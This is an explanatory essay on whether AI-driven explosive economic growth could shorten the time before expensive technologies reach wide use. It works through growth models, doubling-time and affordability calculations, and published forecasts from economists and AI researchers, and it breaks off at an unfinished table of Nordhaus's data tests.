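# Could very fast economic growth after AI shorten the time it takes to deploy new technologies?

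## The claim and the economics needed to follow it

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the value of what people produce. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. In that time, technologies such as electric power and the mobile phone took decades to go from a first working version, which few people could afford, to ordinary use. Some AI researchers and economists expect that AI and robots able to do human work would raise growth to tens of percent a year. On that view, technologies now too expensive for most people could reach them within years instead of generations.

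Tom Davidson illustrated the idea with figures in a 2021 blog post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation where he was a researcher. He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. He wrote that with growth ten times as fast, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from 1880 to 1950, would have taken 7 years. By his reckoning, going from the first commercial mobile phone, sold in 1983, to about 3.5 billion smartphone users by 2021 would have taken 4 years.

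Davidson gets both figures by dividing the elapsed time by ten. The division is sound only if a technology spreads in proportion to the growth of the whole economy, which is the very thing in question. Taken apart, the argument has four links:

1. AI and robots become able to replace human labour in most kinds of work.
2. Output then grows by tens of percent a year.
3. Because of that growth, expensive technologies become affordable sooner.
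4. Because people can afford them sooner, they come into wide use sooner.

### Output, capital, labour and technology

Output, which statisticians measure as gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of all goods and services produced in a year, corrected for inflation. Output per person is that total divided by the population. It roughly equals average income, since whatever a buyer spends becomes someone's earnings. Total output can grow without output per person growing. For example, a country whose population doubles may double its output without anyone becoming richer.

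In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the long study behind the blog post, Davidson (2021) estimates that output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 at the "frontier" (the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes). The 3% growth in world output is higher because population also grew and some poorer countries were catching up.

A growth rate describes a total that adds up very different things, weighting each by its price. Phil Trammell, a Stanford economist, warned on a podcast by the research group Epoch AI that real GDP is therefore "not a quantity", especially when new goods keep appearing. Output could grow by 30% in a year when some goods became far more plentiful and others no more plentiful. Davidson also allows that, in his scenario, fundamental physics might advance no faster than today while other sectors make up the difference.

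Labour is the work people do. Capital is the stock of produced things that people use to produce more, such as machines, buildings, chips and robots. People add to it by saving, which here means not consuming part of what the economy produces and investing that part in new capital. Meanwhile the existing stock wears out. Davidson gives the standard equation for the yearly change in capital:

change in K = s × Y − δ × K

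Here K is capital, Y is output, s is the share of output that people invest, and δ (delta) is the fraction of capital that wears out each year.

Economies also get more out of the same machines and hours of work as methods improve. Economists call this part total factor productivity, or TFP. They cannot observe it directly, so they calculate it as a remainder. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco take the growth of business output and subtract the effects of hours worked, the capital stock, the quality of labour and the state of the business cycle, according to Matthew Klein, who writes the newsletter The Overshoot. TFP includes technology, better organisation and anything else the other terms miss, although people often equate it with technology alone.

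Most of the debate depends on the idea of diminishing returns, which Davidson's blog post illustrates with laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them would raise output. A second billion would help less. After ten billion, another billion would hardly matter, because a laptop needs somebody to use it and there are only so many workers.

A small calculation shows how this affects growth. Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and a capital stock of 300, people invest 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. They invest 25 and lose 15, so capital grows by 10, or 3.3%. Suppose also that the workforce and TFP stay fixed, and that each 1% of extra capital adds only 0.4% to output. Investment is a constant share of output, so it rises more slowly than wear and tear, which grows in line with the capital stock. When output reaches about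 141, investment only replaces the capital that wears out, and growth stops. In models of this kind, output per person can keep rising only if technology improves, because saving alone is not enough.

Machines that could do everything workers do would remove the limit that a fixed labour force places on growth. Davidson's example continues with AI systems that can operate the laptops, so adding more of both keeps raising output. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, makes the same point about factories, which today cannot keep building more factories indefinitely because the labour force is fixed. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's review of the arguments on both sides, describes labour as probably the only key input that people cannot easily increase as the economy grows.

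In the small economy above, suppose each 1% of extra capital, robots included, now adds a full 1% to output. Investment and wear then rise together, and growth continues at 3.3% a year for as long as people keep saving. Growth no longer depends on new ideas, but 3.3% is an ordinary rate. To reach 30% with the same saving rate, each unit of capital would have to produce about four times as much as it does in the example. Explosive growth therefore requires more than removing the shortage of workers.

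### Inventing, affording and deploying

The last two links concern particular technologies, where three events are easy to confuse. First, someone makes a technology work. Later, the people who would have to pay for it can afford it. Later still, most of those who could benefit are using it.

The mobile phone of 1983 worked, but it cost about $10,000, took ten hours to charge and gave half an hour of talk. Affordability is the price of a technology relative to the income or budget of whoever must pay for it, which may be a household, an insurer or a government. It can improve when the price falls or when the payer gets richer. The price of a usable handset fell enormously while incomes grew at their normal pace, so in this case the third and fourth links held and did not depend on the first two.

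Diffusion is the spread of a working technology through its possible users. Deployment time is the time from when a technology first works to when most of those who could benefit are using it. A figure for deployment time means little without its start and end points. Davidson counts 70 years for electrification, while AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives 40, presumably because it uses different points. The 3.5 billion smartphone users of 2021 were a little under half of the world's population, so by a strict reading of "most people", the phone had not quite reached them after 38 years.

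Companies can also be slow to adopt a technology they can afford. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example from his own business in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is easy to set up, and a developer at a large company has no reason to start using it later than one at a startup. Large companies still adopt it many months later, because their lawyers and their security and compliance staff have to approve it first. Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies did, but "not infinitely fast".

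### How each link can fail alone

AI could take over a great deal of desk work while robots remain poor at physical work. Aschenbrenner thinks robotics would cause a delay of a few years at most, because the remaining problems are mainly in software and automated AI researchers would solve them. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, leave rapid progress in robotics out of their model and for that reason stop at 2030. Even so, in their "extreme" scenario AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US growth reaches 15% a year. They attach no probability to that scenario. Their "modest" scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

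Automation may also succeed without producing explosive growth. This is the position of the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they agree that a textbook growth model can turn automation into double-digit growth. Their objection is that the result needs five assumptions to hold at once:

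- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on the things that machines now make, instead of shifting their money to whatever still needs human work or scarce materials.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- Technology itself advances explosively because AI does the research.

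The second of these leads to the problem of weak links, necessary tasks that improve slowly and so hold back the total.

Even if output explodes, whether people can afford new technologies depends on who receives the income. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Compared with the same baseline, wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in all others, so an accountant can afford less and an electrician more. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, summarises an earlier simulation by Korinek and Suh in which growth is about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%. For somebody living on wages alone, a technology's price would then have to fall by more than 85% relative to other goods before it became more affordable than today. Owning capital, or receiving transfers from those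 who do, would change that, but growth does not bring about either by itself.

Where growth happens also matters. Amodei told Patel he worries that growth could be 50% a year in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, but not much above its present pace elsewhere. In that case, a high world average would do little to speed up deployment for the people who now wait longest for new technologies.

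Finally, a technology that is cheap enough may still not be deployed, because a regulator has not approved it or nobody has built the infrastructure it needs. Aschenbrenner concedes some of this. He expects rules to keep human lawyers and doctors in their jobs and society to resist the pace of change. Approval and construction may speed up in a richer and more automated economy, but not necessarily as much as output does.

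### Who expects what

The highest growth predictions come mostly from people in or close to AI companies. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Amodei spoke in February 2026 of something like 10 to 15% a year, in a remark Moll and Imas cite, and of 10 to 20% in his interview with Patel, where he dismissed 300%. Later in 2026 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to count on "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year. Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's advice. In December 2025, ForkLog reported, Musk had predicted double-digit US growth within 12 to 18 months and thought triple digits possible in about five years. In September 2026 he guessed that growth would be about 4% in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk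 predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Moll and Imas regard 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and call that "already massive". In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff and others, the median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year for the United States.

Some of this disagreement is only about dates. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, while the researchers who take the theory of explosive growth most seriously have often considered the whole century. Davidson, in his blog post, gave at least a 10% probability to AI driving explosive growth by 2100. Epoch AI's review put the odds at about even. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk between the researchers Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, Besiroglu gave a 65% probability to explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of human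 tasks, and Clancy gave 10 to 20% once AI is in use throughout the economy. Someone could hold any of these views and still expect 4% growth in 2035.

The economist Cunningham has collected the more formal forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, fourteen in all, dated from March 2023 to September 2025. Twelve of them lie between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points. Of the other two, Korinek and Suh's is 18 points, and the one from GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues built at Epoch AI, is 30. The forecasts are not strictly comparable, since some are for TFP, some for labour productivity and some for output, and the two largest figures are closer to total growth rates than to additions. But these differences in definition cannot explain such a large gap.

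Different assumptions can explain why the forecasts differ. Daron Acemoglu, who has the lowest figure, starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20% of US work tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumes that automation would cut labour costs on each of these tasks by 27%. Because labour is only part of total costs, he estimates that TFP would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade. Korinek and Suh assume that machines can do every task within 20 years and calculate what follows. Acemoglu is estimating the effect of tools much like those of 2024, so the two studies hardly contradict each other. Small changes in the inputs matter too. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence differently, and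 their median estimate was 0.68 points a year, about ten times his.

GATE's 30% growth figure is the model's result for 2035 under its default settings, and Cunningham quotes Erdil as saying that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years.

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) discusses a chart of such forecasts in which Cunningham sorts the forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". These labels fit the public argument fairly well but the studies less well, because Korinek is an economist and his 18% comes from a fairly standard economic model with full automation as a starting assumption. Much of the spread in the compendium is therefore a disagreement about the first link, how much work machines will be able to do and when. Moll and Imas are harder to answer for anyone who expects explosive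 growth soon, since they accept most of what the technologists say about AI and still arrive at 4 to 5%.

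## How growth rates turn into waiting times

The difference between 4% growth and 30% growth is hard to judge from the percentages alone, because growth compounds. Each year's increase is a percentage of a total that already contains the earlier increases. An economy growing at a constant rate g (0.02 for 2%) multiplies its output by 1 + g every year, and so by (1 + g)^t after t years. The doubling time is the t at which this multiple equals 2. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives t × ln(1 + g) = ln 2, and therefore

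doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At ordinary rates, dividing 70 by the percentage comes close enough. At 30% that shortcut gives 2.3 years, while the exact answer is 2.6.

| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Output after 10 years (today = 1) | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
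| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | 51.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

Korinek and colleagues note that income per person in the United States has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, which is close to the top row. The median respondent in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expects 2.5% growth, which would shorten the doubling time to 28 years.

Raising the growth rate tenfold, from 3% to 30%, makes world output double about nine times as fast, in 2.6 years instead of 23.4. Davidson's figure of 7 years for electrification, in his post for Open Philanthropy, assumes a tenfold speedup, so it should be nearly 8. Clancy made a similar conversion in the Asterisk debate. Ten years of 20% growth multiply output by 6.2, which would take about 90 years at 2%. He called this 90 years of technological progress in a decade, but the calculation covers only output.

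Published growth rates are not all measured the same way. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026), the companion page to the paper by Korinek and colleagues, gives a doubling time of 4.5 years for 15% growth, while the table gives 5.0. The paper reports growth as the change in the logarithm of GDP. Its 15.4% for 2030 is equivalent to ordinary percentage growth of 16.6%, which doubles output in 4.5 years.

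### The wait for an expensive treatment

The same algebra gives the time until someone can afford a technology. Suppose its price is R times what a buyer can spend. The buyer's spending power grows at g a year, and the price stays fixed after allowing for general inflation. The buyer can afford the technology once (1 + g)^t equals R, so

wait = ln R / ln(1 + g)

If a treatment costs $1 million and a household can spend $20,000 on it, R is 50. For scale, the average premium for a family's employer health insurance in the United States is $28,303 in 2026, of which the worker pays $7,471, according to *Private Insurance*, a page by the health policy research group KFF. The $20,000 would have to double 5.6 times to reach $1 million, which takes about 198 years at 2% annual growth, 41 at 10%, 15 at 30%, and under 6 at 100%.

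Most of the reduction in waiting time comes from the first increases in growth. Raising growth from 2% to 10% shortens the wait by 157 years, going from 10% to 30% cuts another 26, and going from 30% to 100% cuts 9 more. Even the 4 to 5% growth that Moll and Imas regard as a reasonable baseline would reduce the household's wait to between 80 and 100 years. That is about half the wait at 2%, but still longer than most adults have left to live.

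The 198-year wait also assumes that the household doesn't save. If the $20,000 is a yearly budget and the treatment is a single purchase, the household could set aside the whole budget every year. Without earning interest, it would have $1 million after 35 years at 2% growth and after 10 or 11 years at 30%. The formula fits best when saving doesn't help, as with a drug that costs $1 million every year.

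The growth rate g must measure the growth of this buyer's spending power, not GDP, because the two can grow at different rates. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total labour income in 2030 is almost exactly what it would have been without AI.

### When the price is falling too

If the price falls by a fraction d each year, it is multiplied by 1 − d while spending power is multiplied by 1 + g. The two meet when

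wait = ln R / (ln(1 + g) − ln(1 − d))

The next table continues the illustration with R = 50, once with a fixed price and twice with a falling one.

| Growth of spending power | Wait, price fixed (years) | Wait, price falling 5% a year | Wait, price falling 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 76 | 17.5 |
| 2% | 198 | 55 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 80 | 39 | 14.4 |
| 10% | 41 | 27 | 12.3 |
| 15% | 28 | 20 | 10.8 |
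| 30% | 14.9 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| 100% | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

If the price is fixed, raising growth from 2% to 30% shortens the household's wait by 183 years. The wait shortens by about 43 years if the price falls by 5% a year, and by only 8 if it falls by 20% a year. Faster growth therefore shortens the wait most for technologies whose price would otherwise hardly change, and rather little for those, like mobile phones, that were quickly getting cheaper anyway.

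The formula also covers rising prices. If the treatment's price rose as fast as the household's income, the denominator would be zero and the household would never be able to afford it. The table treats growth and the fall in price as independent, but they may well not be, because the changes that raise output could also lower or raise the price of this treatment.

### When a government pays for everyone

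For a government that pays for all patients, R is its annual bill divided by its budget. The bill is the price multiplied by the number of people it treats each year, and the budget is a share of GDP. The formula for the wait is otherwise the same.

US health spending, public and private, was 18.0% of GDP in 2024, or $15,474 per person, according to *Historical*, the national health spending accounts from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. GDP per person was therefore about $86,000. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the government reserves 1% of GDP for the $1 million treatment and that everyone needs it once in a life of 80 years. Each year, one resident in 80 then needs it, which costs $12,500 per resident, while the budget is $860 per resident. R, the cost divided by the budget, is about 14.5. The wait is 135 years at 2% growth, 28 at 10% and 10 at 30%.

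These waits are shorter than the household's only because of the numbers chosen. The bill would be nearly as large as all current US health spending. If one person in 10,000 needed the treatment each year, treatment would cost $100 per resident, and the government could pay at once out of the same 1%. The number of patients therefore matters as much to a public budget as the price. If that number rises with the population, the relevant g is the growth of output per person, not of total output.

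A government can also spend a larger share. Doubling the share halves R, which shortens the wait by one doubling time. That is 35 years at 2% growth, but under 3 years at 30%.

The physicist Freeman Dyson applied this reasoning to starships in *Interstellar Transport* (1968). He estimated that a ship propelled by nuclear explosions would cost $100 billion, when the yearly output of the United States was only a few times as much. But if output kept growing at 4% a year, it would be a thousand times larger in about 200 years (more precisely, 176). The ship would then take the same share of output as $100 million did in 1968, which was the price of one of the Saturn V rockets the country was already buying. Dyson based his predicted date for the first interstellar voyages on this calculation, so the date depends heavily on the 4% growth rate. At 2%, the same thousandfold increase takes 349 years,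 and at 30% it takes 26.

### When growth rises gradually

These calculations all assume that the new growth rate starts immediately. It would actually take time to build up, so the early years would contribute little. In general, the waiting time is the number of years it takes for the product of the yearly factors (1 + g), each using that year's growth rate, to reach R.

Suppose the household's spending power grows by 2% in the first year, and the growth rate then rises in equal steps to 30% in the eleventh year and stays there. After ten years the household can spend 3.8 times as much as at the start, compared with 13.8 times if growth had been 30% throughout. If the treatment's price stays fixed, the household waits about 20 years for it instead of 15. A similar ten-year climb to 100% growth would nearly double the wait, from 5.6 years to 10.5. Both climbs add about five years, which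 is a larger share of the wait when the final growth rate is higher.

The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues shows the same effect over a shorter period. Growth reaches 15.4% a year by the start of 2030, when GDP is 40% higher than in mid-2026. If the economy had grown at 15.4% throughout, the increase would have been 71%.

### Starting from the level of income

Moll and Imas recommend that forecasters first decide how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. If income is to be M times today's level after n years, the annual rate is M^(1/n) − 1. Being twice as rich in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year. Being ten times as rich requires 16.6%, the rate the extreme scenario reaches in 2030, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. Moll and Imas suspect that most people would arrive at much lower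 growth rates if they started from the income level, but they cite no survey to support this.

If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same income. If it stays at 2% a year for the first five years of a 15-year period, it must then average 6.1% a year over the remaining ten for people to end up twice as rich, and almost 25% a year for them to end up ten times as rich.

Converting growth rates into waiting times shows what a forecast implies. Growth of 5% a year doubles incomes in under 15 years, which somebody who considers it a disappointing result for AI may not have noticed. Growth of 15% makes an economy eight times as large after 15 years, though it sounds like a moderate compromise between 2% and 30%. But the arithmetic cannot show that a tenfold rise is impossible, or even unlikely. Forecasters still have to judge that by their sense of what is plausible, which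 comes from a lifetime of growth at about 2%.

In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* (2021), a review of Davidson's study, the economist Benjamin Jones wrote that growth of 30% a year would make people about 1,000 times richer after 25 years (the exact figure is 706). Americans today have about 100 times the income a person needs to avoid starvation, so all of human history has produced only a hundredfold gain. Jones found it hard to imagine a gain ten times as large in 25 years.

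Davidson's reply was that some people already live at such levels. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, and some of the rich consumed more than $1 million. Bringing everyone up to $1 million would be a hundredfold increase, which takes 18 years at 30% growth. This comparison makes a hundredfold rise easier to picture, because the goods already exist. But it assumes that their prices would hold when eight billion people wanted them, which is doubtful for beachfront land or a personal staff. Davidson also imagined an economist in 1600 wrongly dismissing 3% growth because the economy would have to double every 25 years. The example is a fair warning against rejecting a growth rate because it seems strange, but it gives no reason to expect 30%.

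Thinking in levels also helps interpret the bet Moll has made on his views. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US output per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession would not count. The odds are four to one, so the bet is worth taking for MacAskill's side if they think their probability of winning is above 20%. But one such year would change waiting times very little. If the household's spending power rose by 15% in one year and then went back to growing at 2%, its wait for the treatment would fall from 198 years to about 192.

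## Growth when machines can replace workers

Economists usually work out the effect of automation on growth by changing one assumption in a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. The model combines the earlier equation for the change in capital with an equation for output:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Here L is labour, A is TFP, and a is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Economists call an equation of this form Cobb-Douglas. In a competitive economy, a is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. In the small economy described earlier, a was 0.4. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a survey of growth models, puts it at about a third. The calculations below use a third unless otherwise stated.

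Dividing the equation for the change in capital by K gives the rate at which capital grows:

growth of capital = s × Y/K − δ

With labour and TFP fixed, output per unit of capital (Y/K) falls as capital accumulates, and growth stops when the capital-output ratio (K/Y) reaches s/δ. In the small economy s/δ is 5, which is why output levelled off at about 141. Doubling the saving rate to 50% would raise that level to about 223, but growth would still stop.

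### Replacing the workers

If machines can do all the work, people can add to labour by saving, just as they add to buildings and equipment. Doubling the equipment and the machine workers together doubles output, because the exponents a and 1−a add to one. If K now includes the machine workers, output is proportional to K. Economists call this the "AK" model. Its A is the yearly output of one unit of capital, which Trammell and Korinek describe as the number of machines a machine can build per year.

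The formula for growth is the same as before, but Y/K no longer falls as capital accumulates. So the small economy, with its capital-output ratio of 3, could keep growing at 3.3% a year (25%/3 − 5%) once robots did the work. It would grow by 11.7% a year if people saved half of output, and by 28.3% if they saved all of it. At a ratio of 3, therefore, no saving rate is high enough for explosive growth. To reach 30% a year, the ratio would have to fall to about 1.4 if people save half of output, or about 0.7 if they save a quarter.

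Capital can also multiply before machines do all the work. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines build machines without human help, but making consumer goods still takes people. If the production of consumer goods follows a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of one third on capital, 30% growth in capital raises consumption by only about 9%. The growth in consumption may be the relevant figure for a household waiting for an expensive treatment.

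### What a machine worker would have to cost

A capital-output ratio of 3 describes an economy in which people do the work, and people don't count as capital. If machines replaced them, the capital stock would include the robots and computers as well as the existing buildings and equipment. Whether the ratio would rise or fall depends on how much a machine worker costs.

According to Trammell and Korinek, it becomes worthwhile to start building such machines when capital per worker exceeds the price of a machine worker multiplied by a/(1−a), which is one half when a is one third. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, the full version of Epoch AI's review, use a US capital stock of $70 trillion and a labour force of 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. A machine able to do everything an average American worker does would then be worth building at any price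 up to about $850,000, if it lasted as long as other equipment. Even if the machines don't become cheaper, they can eventually become worth building, because the maximum worthwhile price rises as capital per worker and wages rise.

But machines can be worth building without making the economy grow fast. If machines cost $850,000 each, an economy run by them would have a capital-output ratio of 9, three times today's. Saving 25% of output would not be enough to replace the capital that wears out, so growth would stop while people still did part of the work. In the same model, the ratio at a lower price is 9 × (price / $850,000)^(2/3). The table shows the resulting growth once machines do nearly all the work, assuming 5% depreciation and no improvement in technology.

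| Price of a machine worker | Capital-output ratio | Growth with 25% saving | Growth with 50% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $850,000 | 9 | none | 0.6% |
| $163,000 | 3 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| $54,000 | 1.4 | 12.5% | 30% |
| $19,000 | 0.7 | 30% | 65% |

Erdil and Besiroglu derived a similar condition for AI workers. In their model labour has an exponent of 0.7, technology stands still, and depreciation is small enough to ignore. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if

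cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

With 20% saving, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated that the actual cost was also about $15,000, by assuming that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and calculating what that much computing cost on a leading AI chip of 2023.

The cost in the formula is the price of building a worker, which then works for years, while their $15,000 pays for one year of computing. Under their assumptions about the chip, buying enough hardware for one worker costs about $19,000, before electricity. That raises the required saving rate from 20% to 23%. They also assume that the chip lasts three years, so about a third of the hardware wears out each year. They estimate that depreciation of around 30% doubles the saving that explosive growth requires. That would raise the rate to roughly 47%, somewhat above the 40% that they say East Asian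 countries have reached in the past.

Other uncertainties are larger. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, a high estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu also consider, an AI worker costs ten times as much and people would have to save their entire income. But they cite evidence that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, which would eliminate a tenfold difference in just over eight years. Their estimate also leaves out robots. Adding $100,000 per worker, their figure for an industrial spot-welding robot, would raise the required saving rate from 20% to 83%. Robots may become much cheaper as people build more of them, but for physical work their price matters more than the price of computing.

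In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes into AI workers and 30% into everything else. If an AI worker costs $15,000, that leaves about $6,400 of buildings, vehicles and equipment for each of them, compared with $424,000 for an American worker now. The Cobb-Douglas equation allows this because it lets many poorly equipped workers stand in for fewer well-equipped ones. That may be reasonable for writing software, but it is harder to believe for a steelworks or a hospital. No economy has ever operated with proportions like these, so the model applies the equation far beyond the evidence for it.

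Erdil and Besiroglu raise another objection to their own argument. When a population doubles, the new people consume much of the extra output. AI workers would not, so the existing population would have to consume far more per person, and without new technology that means more of the goods that already exist. They see some truth in this but answer, like Davidson, that the rich already consume at such levels, so everyone else could too without new inventions, if resources allowed.

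### Growth from cheaper computers

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), got growth of 45% a year out of a fairly ordinary model. He gave labour an exponent of 0.25, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. Population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and the price of computers halves every two years. While people do the work, output grows by 4.3%. Once computers can do any job, labour's 0.25 passes to them, which makes their exponent 0.27. In the long run,

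growth = (1% + 0.27 × yearly fall in computer prices) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

Computer prices that halve every two years fall at a continuous rate of 34.7% a year, which gives economic growth of 45% a year and doubles output every 18 months. If prices halved every four years, the same formula would give growth of about 25%. If they stopped falling, it would give 4.3%, no more than before machines replaced workers. Full automation means that falling computer prices affect the whole economy instead of 2% of it, but growth stays this fast only if prices keep falling.

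Hanson called his parameters conservative, and in one respect they are, since the exponents add up to less than one. But he left out depreciation and assumed that people could build new machines and put them to use immediately. The result is also sensitive to the exponents, and raising them by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months. To show that such growth was not absurd, Hanson cited his own projection of historical trends. The projection had wide uncertainty, and its median forecast, which has not come true, was that world output would begin doubling every one to two years around 2025.

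Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result without assuming particular exponents. Once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, output grows at the same rate as computing power. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, or grown by 130% a year. Spending on chips can now grow much faster than the economy because information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US GDP. Once computers make up most of the capital stock, people can buy more of them only out of what the computers produce, so the current growth rate of chip capacity isn't a forecast for output. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, but from that point it would also have to follow the saving formula.

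*Taking AGI Literally*, a draft post by Cunningham, supposes that AI workers double the effective labour force of the United States every year. It uses a Cobb-Douglas economy with a two-thirds labour share and puts GDP growth at a third each year. But those assumptions imply growth of 59%, even before capital adjusts, because doubling labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or 1.59.

Cunningham adds that capital would grow too, and that GDP would soon be roughly doubling every year. In an economy that starts with a capital-output ratio of 3, a 25% saving rate and 5% depreciation, output would grow by about 61% in the first year, 75% in the fifth and 95% in the tenth. These figures leave out the cost of the AI workers. Adding 165 million of them at $19,000 each would cost about $3.1 trillion, a little over a tenth of US GDP. The country could afford the first doubling, but it would take more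 than 40% of its saving if it saved 25% of GDP, and the number of AI workers to buy would double every year.

### Whether people would save enough

Korinek and Suh's forecast of 18% growth depends heavily on saving. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, shows where the figure comes from. Each unit of capital produces half its value in output every year, and 10% of capital wears out. A household decides how much to save by comparing the return on capital with its own impatience, and the economy then grows at

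(50% − 10% − 4%) / 2 = 18%

The 4% is the household's impatience. The 2 measures how strongly it dislikes having much less to consume now than later. To sustain 18% growth, the household has to invest 56% of output every year. If it invested 25%, output would grow only 2.5% a year with the same machines. If it invested 25% and depreciation were 5% instead of 10%, each unit of capital would have to produce 92% of its value a year for output to grow 18%.

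Full automation could raise the saving rate without anyone changing their habits. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital, and automation moves income from wage earners to owners of capital. Suppose wage earners save 10% of their income and owners of capital save 40%. The overall saving rate is then 20% if owners receive a third of all income, and 37% if they receive nine tenths. With a capital-output ratio of 3 and 5% depreciation, that increase in saving would raise growth from 1.7% to 7.3%.

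The saving rate could also fall. Some of the models in the survey assume that retirees hold most of the capital and spend it quickly. Higher returns encourage saving because each dollar saved earns more, but they also discourage it because people need to save less to reach a given future income. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines keep becoming more productive at a steady rate, saving will not fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating, unless people become less and less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. This result applies to the long run and does not establish what the saving rate would be in the first decade or two.

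A difficulty may arise earlier because automation could destroy the wages that help pay for it. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of capital and of AI workers save enough to finance further automation without any saving from wages. An economy stays past that point only if each further step of automation adds at least as much to the owners' saving as to the investment required. Edhan and Hellman find that this can happen even when a step slightly lowers total output, if it shifts enough income to the owners. Their analysis is theoretical and assumes a fixed saving rate for each kind of income. They do not claim that any actual economy is near breakaway.

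### Land and other fixed inputs

Even if machines do all the work, the supply of land is fixed. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources at under 5% and give land an exponent of 0.05, leaving 0.95 for capital, which now includes the machine workers. Accumulating capital then brings diminishing returns again, though much more slowly, and long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by 1 minus capital's exponent. If TFP grows by 1.33% a year, raising that exponent from today's one third to 0.95 raises long-run growth from 2% to nearly 27% a year.

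Explosive growth from ordinary technical progress would take a very long time to arrive. Starting from a capital-output ratio of 3, with 25% saving and 5% depreciation, the fully automated economy would at first grow by about 4.5% a year. Growth would reach 10% after roughly 50 years and 20% after more than 140. These rates would arrive sooner if machine workers were cheaper at the start or if TFP grew faster, for example because AI also did the research.

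### Looking for signs in the data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus asks whether the United States is already moving towards growth of this kind. He defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. His model depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is below one, scarce labour eventually limits output however much capital there is, but if it is above one, capital can take over an ever larger part of production.

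In his example the elasticity is 1.25, the labour force is constant, and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. Growth stays moderate for decades and then shoots up after about 70 years. The acceleration depends on the 10% annual gain. If technology doesn't improve and capital's share starts at a third, output per unit of capital can fall towards 0.4% of its original level with the same elasticity, and growth stops much as it does in Solow's model.

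Nordhaus then looked for six signs in US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
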